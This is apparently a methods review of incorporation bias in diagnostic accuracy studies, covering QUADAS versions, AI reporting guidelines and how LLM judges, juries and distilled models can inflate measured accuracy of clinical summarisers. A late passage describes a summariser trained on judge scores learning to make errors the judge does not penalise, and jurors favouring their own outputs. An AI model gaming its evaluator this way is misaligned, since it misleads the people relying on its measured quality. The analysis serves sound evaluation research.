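Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues collected the evidence for the first revision in *Updating QUADAS*, and several of their findings counted against item 7. Five of 33 published reviews that used QUADAS left the item out, as did 11 of 64 reviewers who answered a survey. Only one other item was omitted more often in either group.

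Three of the 11 explained that the index test could not have been part of the reference standard in the studies they reviewed. Another three said it always was. A question with the same answer for every study doesn't help separate better studies from worse ones, so both groups had some grounds for skipping it. But in the second group's reviews, the problem affected every study, and readers would not have learned about it from the quality ratings.

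Reviewers rating the same studies also disagreed about the answers. Agreement on item 7 ranged from poor to high, and one review reported that items 6 and 7 caused most of its disagreements. In the Valladolid troponin study, for example, one reviewer might answer "yes" because the ambulance sample played no part in the diagnosis, while another might answer "no" because the diagnosis used a hospital measurement of the same protein.

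Evidence that incorporation distorts results was scarce, too. Whiting and colleagues found 101 studies of how design and other factors affect accuracy estimates. Only two of these, both reviews of earlier research, had examined incorporation. One found no association with accuracy, and the other found higher sensitivity and lower specificity where incorporation was present. Whiting and colleagues graded this as "some" evidence, the grade for any source of bias with one to four studies showing an effect. The grade therefore does not measure the size of the effect. It also suits incorporation badly, because arithmetic alone shows that the "either" rule gives T perfect specificity.

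In their table of proposals, Whiting and colleagues wrote "SHOULD THIS BE RETAINED?" beside item 7. Their report predates the meeting at which experts were to settle the content of QUADAS-2, so it explains the doubts about the item but doesn't record the decision to drop it. The item may have been dropped partly because it overlapped with the blinding item. The developers wanted a short tool without overlapping items, and both items apply when a panel sees the index test result.

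#### What QUADAS-2 could miss

In *QUADAS-2*, reviewers assess four domains: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients and timing of tests. Each domain has a few *signalling questions* about features of a study that could cause bias. The two for the reference standard are whether it is likely to classify the target condition correctly and whether assessors interpreted it without knowing the index test result.

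Both questions can have good answers even when there is incorporation. Suppose the reference standard is the two-out-of-three vote by T, S and the second reviewer R, and that S and R read every summary without seeing T's verdicts. The assessors are blind, so the answer to the second question is "yes". The vote is more accurate than S alone, so anyone who would accept S as a reference standard should accept the vote. Every summary goes through the same procedure, so the questions on flow and timing raise no concern either. Yet T scores higher than it would against an equally accurate independent reference.

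QUADAS-2 allows reviewers to add questions, and its website offers a bank of extra ones. But reviewers would first have to think of incorporation, and they may not often do so without a prompt. Whiting and colleagues looked at 13 reviews that had assessed study quality without QUADAS, and only two had considered incorporation.

#### The question returns

Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published *QUADAS-3* in February 2026, basing the revision on new evidence, user feedback and piloting. They restored the incorporation question as 3.4, in a domain now called "Target condition". It is separate from the questions on adequate classification (3.1) and blinding (3.6), so a reviewer could approve of the two-out-of-three vote on both counts and still have to answer "no" to 3.4.

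QUADAS-3 also adds a step near the start, in which reviewers describe an "ideal test accuracy trial" for each question and then compare the real studies with it. In the ideal trial, the reference standard is independent of the index test. The Crohn's disease panel would therefore fall short, even though the investigators had good reasons for showing it the scans. This seems right, since being hard to avoid does not make a bias smaller. The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3 as the current version of the tool.

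### From a "no" to a judgement

In QUADAS-2, a "no" to any signalling question, including one on incorporation, flags a potential problem but does not automatically mean a high risk of bias. Reviewers rate the risk as low, high or unclear, using guidance they wrote beforehand for their topic. At least two people should pilot the tool independently, and the team refines it if they disagree too often. Reviewers should use "unclear" only when a study reports too little to judge. Signalling questions have the same supporting role in QUADAS-3.

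The guidance on incorporation could sensibly depend on how many labels the index test changed. The evaluation of the blood test for microbial DNA would get a "no", but a reviewer could fairly rate its risk from incorporation as low, because the detection rate barely changed when the investigators removed the test's own results from the reference standard. The troponin T study provides no similar grounds for a low rating. Some conclusions would stand even with a high-risk rating, such as the unfavourable one in the study of blocked shunts.

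With QUADAS-2, reviewers rated each study as a whole, whereas with QUADAS-3 they rate individual estimates. This helps with studies like the one in Valladolid, where a reviewer could answer question 3.4 differently for the ambulance and hospital samples.

Adding up the QUADAS answers to get a quality score defeats the purpose of assessing incorporation separately. The developers of QUADAS have advised against such scores from the start, but 11 of the 33 reviews that Whiting and colleagues examined calculated one. Four reviews used 10 out of 14 as the cut-off for high quality. A study that failed only item 7, on incorporation, would score 13 and pass, however much incorporation had inflated its results.

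### Reporting guidelines for studies of AI

STARD now has an extension, STARD-AI, for diagnostic accuracy studies in which the index test is an AI system. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) present it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. After consulting more than 240 people, they settled on 18 new or modified items, which bring the total to 40.

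*AUDIT-AI*, a planned evaluation of software that detects AI-written text, paraphrases all 40 STARD-AI items and sets out where its protocol addresses them. One new item, number 12, covers who labelled the data, their expertise and the procedure they followed. Authors must still describe the reference standard and justify choosing it. Item 17b in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, which covers blinding, has the same wording as in STARD 2015. Another new item covers whether the researchers stored the AI's outputs so that others can audit them. An outside team with those outputs and the original cases could relabel the cases and recalculate accuracy.

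None of the 40 items, as *AUDIT-AI* paraphrases them, mentions labels made by a model. Authors who used an LLM for labelling would still have to disclose it, because nobody could replicate their reference standard without knowing which model they used and how they prompted it. But no item specifically lists these details, and an author could describe the labelling procedure without thinking of the model as a labeller.

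*AUDIT-AI* also shows how a study can use these items to rule out incorporation. Its reference standard is the known authorship of each text, which is either a human-written paper from 1995 to 2020 or the output of an AI pipeline that the researchers built. The labels come from each text's source, so the detectors' results cannot affect them. Researchers can rarely label clinical summaries this way unless they planted the errors themselves.

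*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is the guideline that deals most directly with model-made labels. It extends a reporting standard for prediction models to healthcare studies of LLMs, including those on summarisation. If a study involves labelling, authors should report how the labellers worked and include the instructions with examples (item 8a). They should also report the number of annotators, the share of the data labelled by more than one of them, and how well they agreed (8b). Item 8c covers the annotators' background and experience or the "characteristics of any models involved in labelling". All three items apply to every type of LLM study.

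Authors must also report the name, version and last training date of the LLM they are studying (item 6a). A reader could compare this with the entry on labelling to see whether the same model wrote the summaries and labelled them, which would make the evaluation circular. For evaluation studies, Gallifant and colleagues require authors to report, where applicable, how well their metric correlates with human evaluation of the text. This includes metrics supplied by an LLM judge.

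However, "characteristics" is a vague word, and an author could list a labelling model's size and release date without mentioning that it is closely related to the summariser. TRIPOD-LLM also has no counterpart to STARD's item 13b, so if the hospital used an LLM judge as its reviewer S, it would not have to report whether the judge had seen T's verdicts.

A third guideline, REFINE, appeared in February 2026. In *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) count STARD-AI among the frameworks developed before generative AI was widely used, and offer 44 items meant to fill the gap. Under item 4.7, authors report the type of reference standard, the number and qualifications of annotators, and how the annotators resolved disagreements. The examples of reference standards are pathology results, radiology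 reports, clinical follow-up and expert panels, and the examples of annotators are all doctors or groups of doctors.

REFINE mentions LLM judges under a different heading, in item 5.1, which covers the method of evaluating a model's output. Mese and colleagues list "LLM-as-a-judge scoring" there as one possible method, alongside human review and measures of text overlap. Item 5.2 requires the number, specialty, experience, training and level of agreement of any human evaluators, but there is no matching list for an LLM judge. An author who treats the judge's scores as an evaluation method, and not as a reference standard, could therefore report less about the judge than about a human rater doing the same job.

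Item 5.10 comes closer to addressing whether a model can serve as the reference standard. Mese and colleagues want researchers who compare an LLM with a specialised AI system to report the result as a technical benchmark, distinct from a clinical reference standard. The same reasoning seems to apply to gold labels from an LLM judge, but the item is about comparing performance and doesn't mention labels. Neither REFINE nor TRIPOD-LLM explicitly requires authors to state whether the model that made the labels is the same as the model under evaluation, or related to it. Reviewers would need to know this to answer question 3.4 of QUADAS-3 for an LLM judge.

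## How often incorporation occurs in medical studies and how much it matters

In the hospital's example, incorporation added between 2 and 25 percentage points to T's specificity or sensitivity, depending on the rule. To measure the effect of a design flaw in practice, researchers have collected many studies of the same test and compared the accuracy reported by studies with the flaw and studies without it. Few such results exist for incorporation, and most are imprecise.

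### A single number for accuracy

These comparisons need one number per study, and most use the *diagnostic odds ratio* (DOR). T's DOR is the odds that it flags a faulty summary (140 to 60) divided by the odds that it flags a sound one (80 to 720):

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{140/60}{80/720} = 21$$

A test that flags faulty and sound summaries equally often has a DOR of 1. The *relative diagnostic odds ratio* (RDOR) is the DOR in studies with a given flaw divided by the DOR in studies of the same test without the flaw. An RDOR above 1 means the flawed studies report higher accuracy. For example, T's DOR would be about 34 at a hospital that judged it by the two-out-of-three vote and about 15 at a hospital that used an equally accurate reference standard independent of T, so the RDOR would be about 2.3.

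A program with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has the same DOR as T, 21, but would raise 240 false alarms on the sound summaries instead of 80. A flaw that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity can therefore leave the DOR unchanged. One of the two earlier reviews of incorporation that Whiting and colleagues found had reported this pattern.

### Comparisons across many tests

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) made the first large comparison of this kind in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*. They took 184 studies from published meta-analyses, containing 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, of which only 15 met all eight quality criteria. Their main results include no estimate for incorporation. The closest estimate is for studies in which whoever interpreted the reference standard knew the index test result, which Kohn and colleagues would count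 as incorporation.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) did estimate the effect of incorporation, in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They used 31 meta-analyses, covering 487 studies, and included none of the meta-analyses that Lijmer and colleagues had used. The tests ranged from physical examination to laboratory tests and scans. Pairs of reviewers recorded the design of each study, and a regression model estimated the effects of 13 design features together, so that the effect of one flaw would not be mistaken for that of another. Only one of the 487 studies met the reviewers' standards on all 13 features.

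The table gives the RDORs most relevant here, with 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of values reasonably compatible with the data:

| Design feature | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Index test forms part of the reference standard | No estimate in the main results | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Knowledge of one test's result when interpreting the other | 1.3 (1.0–1.9), reference standard only | 1.1 (0.8–1.6), either test |
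| Different patients get different reference standards | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Composite reference standard | No estimate in the main results | 0.9 (0.5–1.8) |
| Separate groups of patients and controls | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3), severe cases and healthy controls |

The estimated RDOR for incorporation is 1.4, based on 24 studies in eight meta-analyses. If T's specificity stayed at 90%, an RDOR of 1.4 would raise its apparent sensitivity from 70% to 77%. But the interval around the estimate corresponds to sensitivities from 62% to 87%, so the data do not establish whether incorporation raises or lowers apparent sensitivity.

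The intervals in the two studies are not directly comparable because Lijmer and colleagues assumed that a flaw has the same effect in every meta-analysis, whereas Rutjes and colleagues allowed the effect to vary. Rutjes and colleagues say this is why their intervals are wider, even though they had more studies. The intervals from Lijmer and colleagues may therefore be too narrow.

Those 24 studies also provide the best available count of how common incorporation is. They make up 5% of the sample but come from only about a quarter of the meta-analyses, so the problem seems to cluster around particular tests and diseases. The meta-analyses appeared between 1999 and 2002, so the count is old.

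### The 60% figure

The Catalog of Bias entry on incorporation gives a much more definite number. Its "Impact" section reports that studies using two or more reference standards had odds ratios 60% higher, on average, than studies using one. Readers could easily take this as the effect of incorporation.

The figure is the RDOR of 1.6 that Rutjes and colleagues reported for *differential verification*, in which some patients get one reference standard and others get another. For example, patients with a positive scan might have surgery to confirm the diagnosis, while doctors simply follow up those with a negative scan. The index test need not be part of either standard, so the figure does not measure the effect of incorporation. It does not apply to composite reference standards either, although "two or more reference standards" could suggest one. Composites had an RDOR of 0.9.

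Even for differential verification, the interval includes 1. With specificity fixed at 90%, a 60% higher DOR would raise T's sensitivity only from 70% to 79%.

### Comparisons within one field

Combining results from many kinds of test could hide a large effect of incorporation on some of them. *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?* (Westwood, Whiting and Kleijnen, 2005) covered a single condition, urinary tract infection in children. It included 187 studies rated with the original QUADAS and had enough data to analyse seven groups of tests separately.

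Incorporation made a clear difference in one group, the 22 studies that used a microscope to look for bacteria in urine. Studies with incorporation had a DOR 3.0 times as high as the others (1.6–5.5). This is the strongest evidence of inflation in any of these comparisons, but the estimate is unstable. It was 24.5 (1.0–604.4) before the model took account of whether the laboratory had used a Gram stain, a dye that makes bacteria easier to see. Westwood and colleagues also tested 14 QUADAS items and several other variables in each group, and kept those with the strongest associations. Some associations would probably appear by chance in such a search, and the ones kept tend to look larger than they are. Westwood and colleagues say their results should only be used to generate hypotheses.

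In *Methodological quality of test accuracy studies included in systematic reviews*, Morris, Selman and colleagues (2011) did a similar analysis of 300 obstetrics and gynaecology studies from ten reviews. The studies covered tests that predict whether a baby will be small and tests for cancer in the lymph nodes. No QUADAS item had a significant effect on accuracy in the final analysis. Gynaecology studies that did not explain why patients had dropped out at first seemed to report higher accuracy, but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the studies to which the question did not apply. Incorporation may have been rare in this sample. For instance, an ultrasound scan of the mother's arteries does not normally help to decide whether a newborn counts as small.

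A more recent analysis, *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* (Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues, 2024), had quality ratings for 308 studies of tests for blood clots in the veins and related disorders. The RDOR was 1.22 (0.62–2.41) for studies whose reference standard reviewers had not rated as low risk. This rating covers every problem with the reference standard, and QUADAS-2 has no core question on incorporation, so the result does not isolate the effect of incorporation.

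Boschetti and colleagues also looked at studies in which experts decided who had the disease. Compared with studies that used other reference standards, sensitivity was 9.6 points lower in ultrasound studies, and specificity was 11.8 points lower in studies of other scans. Higher figures might be expected if experts who have seen the index test regularly inflate its accuracy. But expert judgement differs from other reference standards in many ways besides access to the index test, so these results do not show that incorporation lowers accuracy, only that its effect is hard to separate from everything else that varies between studies.

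The broader literature is no more conclusive. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports consistent evidence for the effects of several design features, including separate control groups and both forms of verification bias. Incorporation is not among them, and the review describes the evidence for other sources of bias as limited.

### Why the arithmetic still holds

Whenever incorporation changes a case's reference label to match the index test result, it turns a disagreement between the two into an agreement. The regressions measure how much reported accuracy differs between published studies with incorporation and other published studies of the same test. That difference can be small or uncertain even when incorporation has changed many labels.

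Rutjes and colleagues had only 24 studies, so they could have missed a large effect. Their interval extends to 2.8, so it includes the RDOR of 2.3 from the two-out-of-three vote in the hospital's example.

Poor reporting probably also made the comparison less accurate. When no more than 10% of studies failed to report a feature, Rutjes and colleagues put those studies in the potentially flawed group. They did this for incorporation, so some of the 24 studies in that group may not have had it. Conversely, 125 of the 487 studies did not define a positive result on the reference standard, and some of these could have used the index test without saying so. Both kinds of misclassification tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups.

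Even when the incorporation is the same, the RDOR also depends on which reference standard the comparison studies used. T's DOR under the two-out-of-three vote is 34. If the comparison studies had a perfect reference standard, T's DOR in them would be 21 and the RDOR would be 1.6. If they relied on the single reviewer S, those figures would be about 9 and 3.6. If the hospital instead used the panel that adopts T's verdict in a quarter of disagreements, the RDOR relative to studies with a perfect reference standard would be almost exactly 1, even though T had changed 47 labels.

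The DOR works worst in the most blatant cases of incorporation. Under the "either" rule, T has no false positives, so calculating the DOR means dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each cell, as Morris and colleagues did for tables with an empty cell. This gives T a DOR of about 3,600, but that value depends mainly on the choice of 0.5.

Boschetti and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet measure this kind of bias directly, because that would require many studies of the same test with different designs. For incorporation, a single study can be enough if investigators recalculate accuracy with the index test left out of the reference standard, as they did for the blood test for microbial DNA. The patients and the index test results stay the same, so differences between studies can't explain the change. However, the new reference standard may be less accurate than the old one,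 which would also affect the result.

### When a competing test is in the reference standard

Incorporation can distort a comparison between two tests even if the new test is not part of the reference standard. Chiesa, Pacifico and colleagues (2015), in *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, reviewed 18 studies that evaluated procalcitonin as a test for sepsis in the first three days of life. Procalcitonin is a substance in the blood that rises during bacterial infection. In 10 of the 18 studies, the reference standard included a test that the researchers were comparing with procalcitonin, such as C-reactive protein (CRP), a more established blood marker.

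This would tend to favour CRP. Suppose the hospital already uses T and is considering U, which is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of those of T and S. Under the "either" rule for T and S, T again has an apparent sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 100%, but U's are 47% and 89%. The hospital would reject U as worse only because the labels were based partly on T's results and not on U's.

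Procalcitonin may have been at less of a disadvantage than U is in this example. If it and CRP tend to be wrong about the same babies, procalcitonin would share some of CRP's advantage. The net effect cannot be worked out from these studies because they differed in too many other ways. Reported sensitivity ranged from 47% to 100% and specificity from 35% to 100%. The cut-offs ranged from 0.235 to 100 nanograms per millilitre, and in 16 of the 18 studies the cut-off was apparently chosen after the results were known. Only two studies reported whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. Chiesa and colleagues decided not to pool the results.

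Worster and Carpenter say that independence is rarely a problem when the index test and the reference standard are both laboratory tests, but the sepsis studies give a reason to check even then. Because blood cultures miss some infections, researchers also counted babies as having sepsis if doctors had diagnosed it without a positive culture. Doctors can use other laboratory results to make that diagnosis, which makes those results part of the reference standard.

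### When doctors have already used the test

In the BNP study of heart failure, the cardiologists saw the chest X-rays but not the BNP results, so the reference standard was independent of the BNP results but not of the X-rays. The study was designed to evaluate BNP and reported on X-rays only incidentally, so a reader could reject the X-ray finding on heart size and still accept the finding on BNP.

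Kohn and colleagues think the same objection applies to any study that uses the treating doctor's final diagnosis as its reference standard. Their examples include studies of heart ultrasound in emergency departments that accepted the doctor's diagnosis of unstable angina, a condition in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. The doctors had almost certainly used the ultrasound to reach that diagnosis. In the view of Kohn and colleagues, such a study measures how well the test predicts the diagnosis, and is more informative about how doctors think than about the test. Other studies explicitly include the test result in the definition of the disease. Kohn and colleagues cite one that did this with a scan for gallbladder inflammation, and the Catalog of Bias describes others that did it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer.

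Researchers often have no better option. In the study of blocked shunts in children, the neurosurgeons could hardly have decided responsibly whether to operate without looking at the scans. Worster and Carpenter think it was probably reasonable to use that decision as the reference standard, because there was no generally accepted alternative. They note that other recent studies had used similar definitions. Pavlou and colleagues defend it on the same grounds. The shunt study's investigators acknowledged that they had probably overestimated sensitivity.

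This defence justifies doing the study, but it doesn't make the estimates correct. Worster and Carpenter's point about tests that look poor despite incorporation is therefore more useful to readers. A hospital that rejected T on this basis would need to know only that incorporation had inflated the estimates, not by how much.

The argument assumes that a test's apparent accuracy is higher than its true accuracy, but most reference standards contain errors besides incorporation, and these can lower apparent accuracy. Suppose the hospital's panel adopts T's verdict in only a tenth of their disagreements. T's apparent sensitivity is then 63% and its apparent specificity is 88%, both below the true values, because the panel's own mistakes lower them more than its deference to T raises them. The hospital would be wrong to conclude that T is even worse than it looks. In the shunt study, the argument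 holds if the surgeons made few mistakes, such as operating on a child whose shunt was working or sending home a child whose shunt was blocked. If they made many, the scans could have been better than the study suggested.

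## When an LLM judge is the test, the reference standard or both

Troponin becomes part of a reference standard only if someone includes it in the definition of the disease or shows the result to the panel. But the same language model can write a clinical summary, look for errors in it and grade the result. To find incorporation in an evaluation of these summaries, a reader therefore has to identify what is being tested, what counts as the truth, and whether the system being tested helped produce that truth.

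A model can contribute to the reference standard it is tested against in two ways. In strict incorporation, its existing output on a case counts toward that case's label, as T's flags did under the "either" rule. Alternatively, the same model can produce the label in a separate run with a different prompt. The label then doesn't include the earlier verdict, but the model will often repeat its own mistakes, and the resulting bias depends on how strongly the errors in the two runs are correlated. The two troponin samples in the Valladolid study were related in much the same way. The answer to question 3.4 of QUADAS-3, on whether the reference standard is independent of the index test, should be "no" in both situations.

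### A judge checked against clinicians

Suppose the hospital wants to know how good its LLM judge S is, and asks doctors to label the 1,000 summaries. S is the index test and the doctors' labels are the reference standard. S has no part in those labels, so there is no incorporation bias, but the labels can still be wrong. If S flags a missing drug allergy that the doctors overlook, the hospital records a false alarm. If the doctors see S's scores before labelling the summaries, there is also review bias.

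Kocaman (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, warns of a "circular validation issue", in which an LLM judge must itself be evaluated before anyone can rely on it. Kocaman adds that a model good enough to judge a specialised task would be better used to do the task. The warning is right, and checking the judge against clinicians resolves the circularity. The second argument seems weaker, because checking one claim against a record is often easier than writing the whole summary, and evaluators can give a judge material that the summariser never had, such as a doctor's own note.

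Information can also leak from the reference standard into the test. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a jury of three models with 300 scores from expert panels. The jury was consistently stricter than the experts, and the researchers later calibrated it on those same scores. The comparison before calibration is a fair test, but agreement measured on the same scores afterwards would be too high because the experts' scores had already been used to adjust the jury.

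### An error detector checked against another model's labels

The hospital could also test its error-flagging software T against labels from S, where S is an LLM. T is the index test and S's labels are treated as the truth. T's output doesn't contribute to those labels as long as S never sees T's flags and nobody merges the two sets of verdicts. The main danger is that T and S make correlated errors. In the earlier example, a moderate overlap between their mistakes was enough to inflate T's figures, and the overlap could well be larger if both run on the same underlying model.

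Developers sometimes create the overlap on purpose. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks, and describes distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. This is a sensible way to get a cheap judge. But suppose the hospital trains a small model on S's labels and then measures it against S's labels on new summaries. A perfect imitation would score 100% on both sensitivity and specificity, even though its true sensitivity would be 80% and its true specificity 95%, the same as S's.

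The comparison would even penalise the small model for improving on S. S misses 40 of the 200 faulty summaries. If the small model caught 10 of those 40 and otherwise copied S, its true sensitivity would rise to 85%, but its apparent specificity would fall to 98.75% because the hospital would count the 10 correct flags as false alarms. This isn't strict incorporation, since S labels the new summaries without using the small model's output. A high score shows that the small model imitates S well, but the hospital still needs to measure how accurate S is.

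### A summariser scored by a judge

Often the system under test is the summariser itself, and the judge's verdicts are the only evidence of its quality. There is no two-by-two table, because the summariser gives no verdict that could fill the rows. The summary takes the place of the patient, and the judge's tally works like a survey of how common a disease is. If *p* is the true share of faulty summaries, and *Se* and *Sp* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then

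$$\text{observed error rate} = p \times Se + (1-p) \times (1-Sp)$$

The first term covers the errors the judge catches, and the second covers its false alarms. Suppose a summariser makes a serious error in 10% of its summaries, and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In 1,000 summaries, the judge flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 27 of the 900 sound ones, so the measured error rate is 10.7%. This is close to the true 10% only because the 20 misses and the 27 false alarms nearly cancel.

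Now give the same judge a summariser built on a related model, which also makes errors in 10% of its summaries. The judge tends to misread records in the same places, so it catches only half of them:

| Summariser | True error rate | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the judge | 10% | 80% | 97% | 10.7% |
| Related, equally good | 10% | 50% | 97% | 7.7% |
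| Related, clearly worse | 16% | 50% | 97% | 10.5% |

Two equally good summarisers appear to differ by 3 points, and the one related to the judge could make errors in 16% of its summaries and still come out slightly ahead. When there is no sensitivity or specificity to inflate, the bias makes the favoured summariser's measured error rate too low relative to its rival's.

A judge that is equally inaccurate for every system does less harm. If it caught 80% of both summarisers' errors and had a 3% false-positive rate, true error rates of 10% and 16% would be measured as 10.7% and 15.3%. The gap would shrink from 6 points to 4.6, but the better summariser would still rank first. Rankings hold as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system. They might differ, for example, if the judge shares an origin with one of the summarisers.

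In the extreme case, the same model writes the summaries and judges them. This happens in a demonstration in the documentation for *MedHELM*, a collection of medical tests for LLMs maintained by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, writes plain-language discharge summaries of up to 120 words and is also their only judge. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness, safety, clarity and conciseness, and the final score is the average. One of the invented patients has chronic kidney disease and should avoid ibuprofen and similar painkillers. If the model leaves out that warning because it gives it too little weight, it may also fail to mark the summary down for completeness.

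CRFM offers this as a software tutorial, and it runs on only two cases, so the scores aren't evidence about Qwen. But a data scientist who used the same configuration for a real evaluation would introduce the same circularity.

In diagnostic terms, a judge related to the summariser makes errors correlated with the summariser's, while an unrelated judge is an ordinary imperfect reference standard. Neither case is strict incorporation, because the label is supposed to depend on the summary. A different summary might well have a different correct verdict.

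### Clinicians editing a model's draft

Labelling from scratch is slow, so a hospital might have an LLM draft the labels and ask doctors to correct them. A report could then truthfully describe the final labels as reviewed by clinicians. How much the LLM's involvement matters depends on which model wrote the draft.

If T drafted the labels and the hospital then tests T against them, each label that a doctor leaves unchanged is T's own answer. This combines review bias, because the doctors see T's answer first, with strict incorporation, because that answer becomes the reference label unless someone changes it. Doctors who have to justify each change may well defer to T more often than the panel in the earlier example did. If they left T's draft unchanged in two thirds of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, T's apparent sensitivity and specificity would be 87% and 96%, compared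 with true values of 70% and 90%.

If another model wrote the draft, the labels don't include T's verdicts. T can still appear more accurate than it is if it makes the same mistakes as that model and the doctors don't correct them.

The same applies to reference summaries, which evaluators use as the standard for comparing other summaries. Because omissions are harder to spot than false statements, a doctor may correct every false statement in a draft but miss that it leaves out an allergy. The edited reference then omits the allergy. A judge that relies on this reference will treat a summary without the allergy as complete, and may mark down one that includes the allergy for adding unnecessary detail.

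Researchers can avoid these problems by having people write the first draft. For CLEVER, doctors wrote 500 test cases from scratch, and at least two other physicians reviewed each one. Doctors also compared the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them. The study still had a conflict of interest, because John Snow Labs, the company behind the evaluation, had trained two of the three models tested.

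A model can also alter a reference standard by deciding which cases stay in it. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *MedHELM* that some of their reference answers used facts from the patient's record that the tested models had never received. They asked GPT-4o mini, one of the nine models in the ranking, to flag these answers so that they could recalculate the results without them. GPT-4o mini could have flagged reference answers that made its own work look bad. However, the ranking did not change, and the flagged and unflagged cases received similar scores, so there is no sign that this happened.

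### A jury that includes the model under test

Evaluators often replace a single judge with a jury of several models and average their scores or count their votes. They hope this will reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. But the models that work well in a jury are usually ones that people also want to test.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026, journal version) ranked nine models on 37 sets of tasks. Many sets had exact answers, but 13 required free text, such as a clinical note or a hospital course. A jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the free text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score was the mean of the nine ratings. All three jurors were also among the nine ranked models. Of the other six, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from the same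 companies as a juror, while DeepSeek R1 and the two Gemini models did not.

When GPT-4o wrote a note, a third of the note's score came from GPT-4o. The tested model was therefore part of the reference standard, and the answer to question 3.4 is "no". The mechanism is still correlated errors, because GPT-4o judged the note afresh as a juror. Using a jury reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose GPT-4o gave its own notes half a point more than they deserved on every criterion. Its average would rise by a sixth of a point, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In clinical note generation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.83 and GPT-4o 0.80, so an advantage of that size would be larger than the gap between them and enough to decide which model scored higher.

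The scores are some evidence against a large distortion. DeepSeek R1 tied for first place in note generation with 0.85, although all three jurors came from competing companies. Llama, a juror, came second to last with 0.76. Favouritism didn't determine the whole ranking, but it may have changed the order of models with similar scores.

The researchers also tested whether the choice of jurors mattered. They compared seven juries, and the rankings correlated strongly, with the same two models at the top in 12 of the 13 sets of tasks. They describe the juries as all seven possible three-judge combinations from their pool, but no pool yields exactly seven groups of three, since four models give four groups and five give ten. Seven is the number of ways to choose one, two or three jurors from the original three. If those were the juries compared, they shared most of their members, and every juror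 was still a model in the ranking. The high correlations would then show that the three jurors mostly agree, but would be little evidence of what an outside jury would have found.

They also report that Claude gave the lowest average scores of the jurors, with a mean of 3.9 for accuracy against 4.4 from GPT-4o. A juror that scores every note low doesn't affect the ranking. The relevant comparison is between the scores each juror gave its own notes and the scores the other two gave the same notes.

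Strict incorporation arises if the system under test is an error detector that also votes on the reference labels. For example, T, S and another LLM might label summaries by majority vote, and the hospital might then measure T against those labels. This is the two-out-of-three rule from the earlier example.

A larger jury would further reduce each juror's influence, but only if the jurors make different mistakes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that majority voting reduced self-preference without eliminating it, partly because jurors from different companies passed the same faulty answers. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) makes the same point. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that someone who knows where judges come from could deliberately assemble a panel that favours one family of models.

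### A summariser trained or filtered by its own judge

Developers use LLM judges to improve summarisers as well as to measure them. The simplest method is filtering, in which the judge checks each draft and the summariser writes a new one if the judge flags an error. The hospital receives only drafts that the judge has cleared.

If the hospital then evaluates the system with the same judge, and the judge gives the same verdict the second time, the reported error rate is zero. This is strict incorporation in its purest form, since the verdict that selected the summary is also the verdict that grades it. The true error rate is not zero. Assume that each new draft has a 10% chance of containing a serious error and that the judge's specificity is 97%. The share of faulty summaries among those that the judge clears is

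$$\frac{p\,(1-Se)}{p\,(1-Se) + (1-p)\,Sp}$$

With a sensitivity of 80%, the result is 2.2%. With a sensitivity of 50%, which the hospital might get if the judge is related to the summariser, it is 5.4%. Filtering makes the summaries much better in both cases, and a hospital would be right to use it. But this judge missed every error that remains, so scoring the summaries again with the same judge will not find them.

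Training on a judge's scores works less directly. The developer rewards the summariser for drafts that the judge rates highly, so it produces more of them. Some of the improvement is real, but the summariser may also learn to make the kinds of error that the judge does not penalise, such as leaving out an awkward detail instead of getting it wrong. If the hospital later scores new summaries with that judge, the summariser's errors will be more strongly correlated with the judge's because of the training, even though none of the judge's old verdicts count toward the new labels.

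A judge can be related to a summariser through the summariser's training data alone. For example, a developer might take an open model from one company and train it on summaries written by another company's model. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI coach for dental hygiene, treats model family and training data as separate ties. Its panel includes judges from the trained model's family, judges from the family of the model that produced the training data, and judges from neither. Each judge scored the same 1,200 responses, so the design can show which tie matters. A rule that the judge and summariser must come from different companies would still allow a judge related through the training data.

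### How QUADAS-3 would rate each arrangement

QUADAS-3 is designed for diagnostic tests, but its questions on accuracy (3.1), independence (3.4) and blinding (3.6) also apply reasonably well to LLM judges. "Yes" is the favorable answer to all three.

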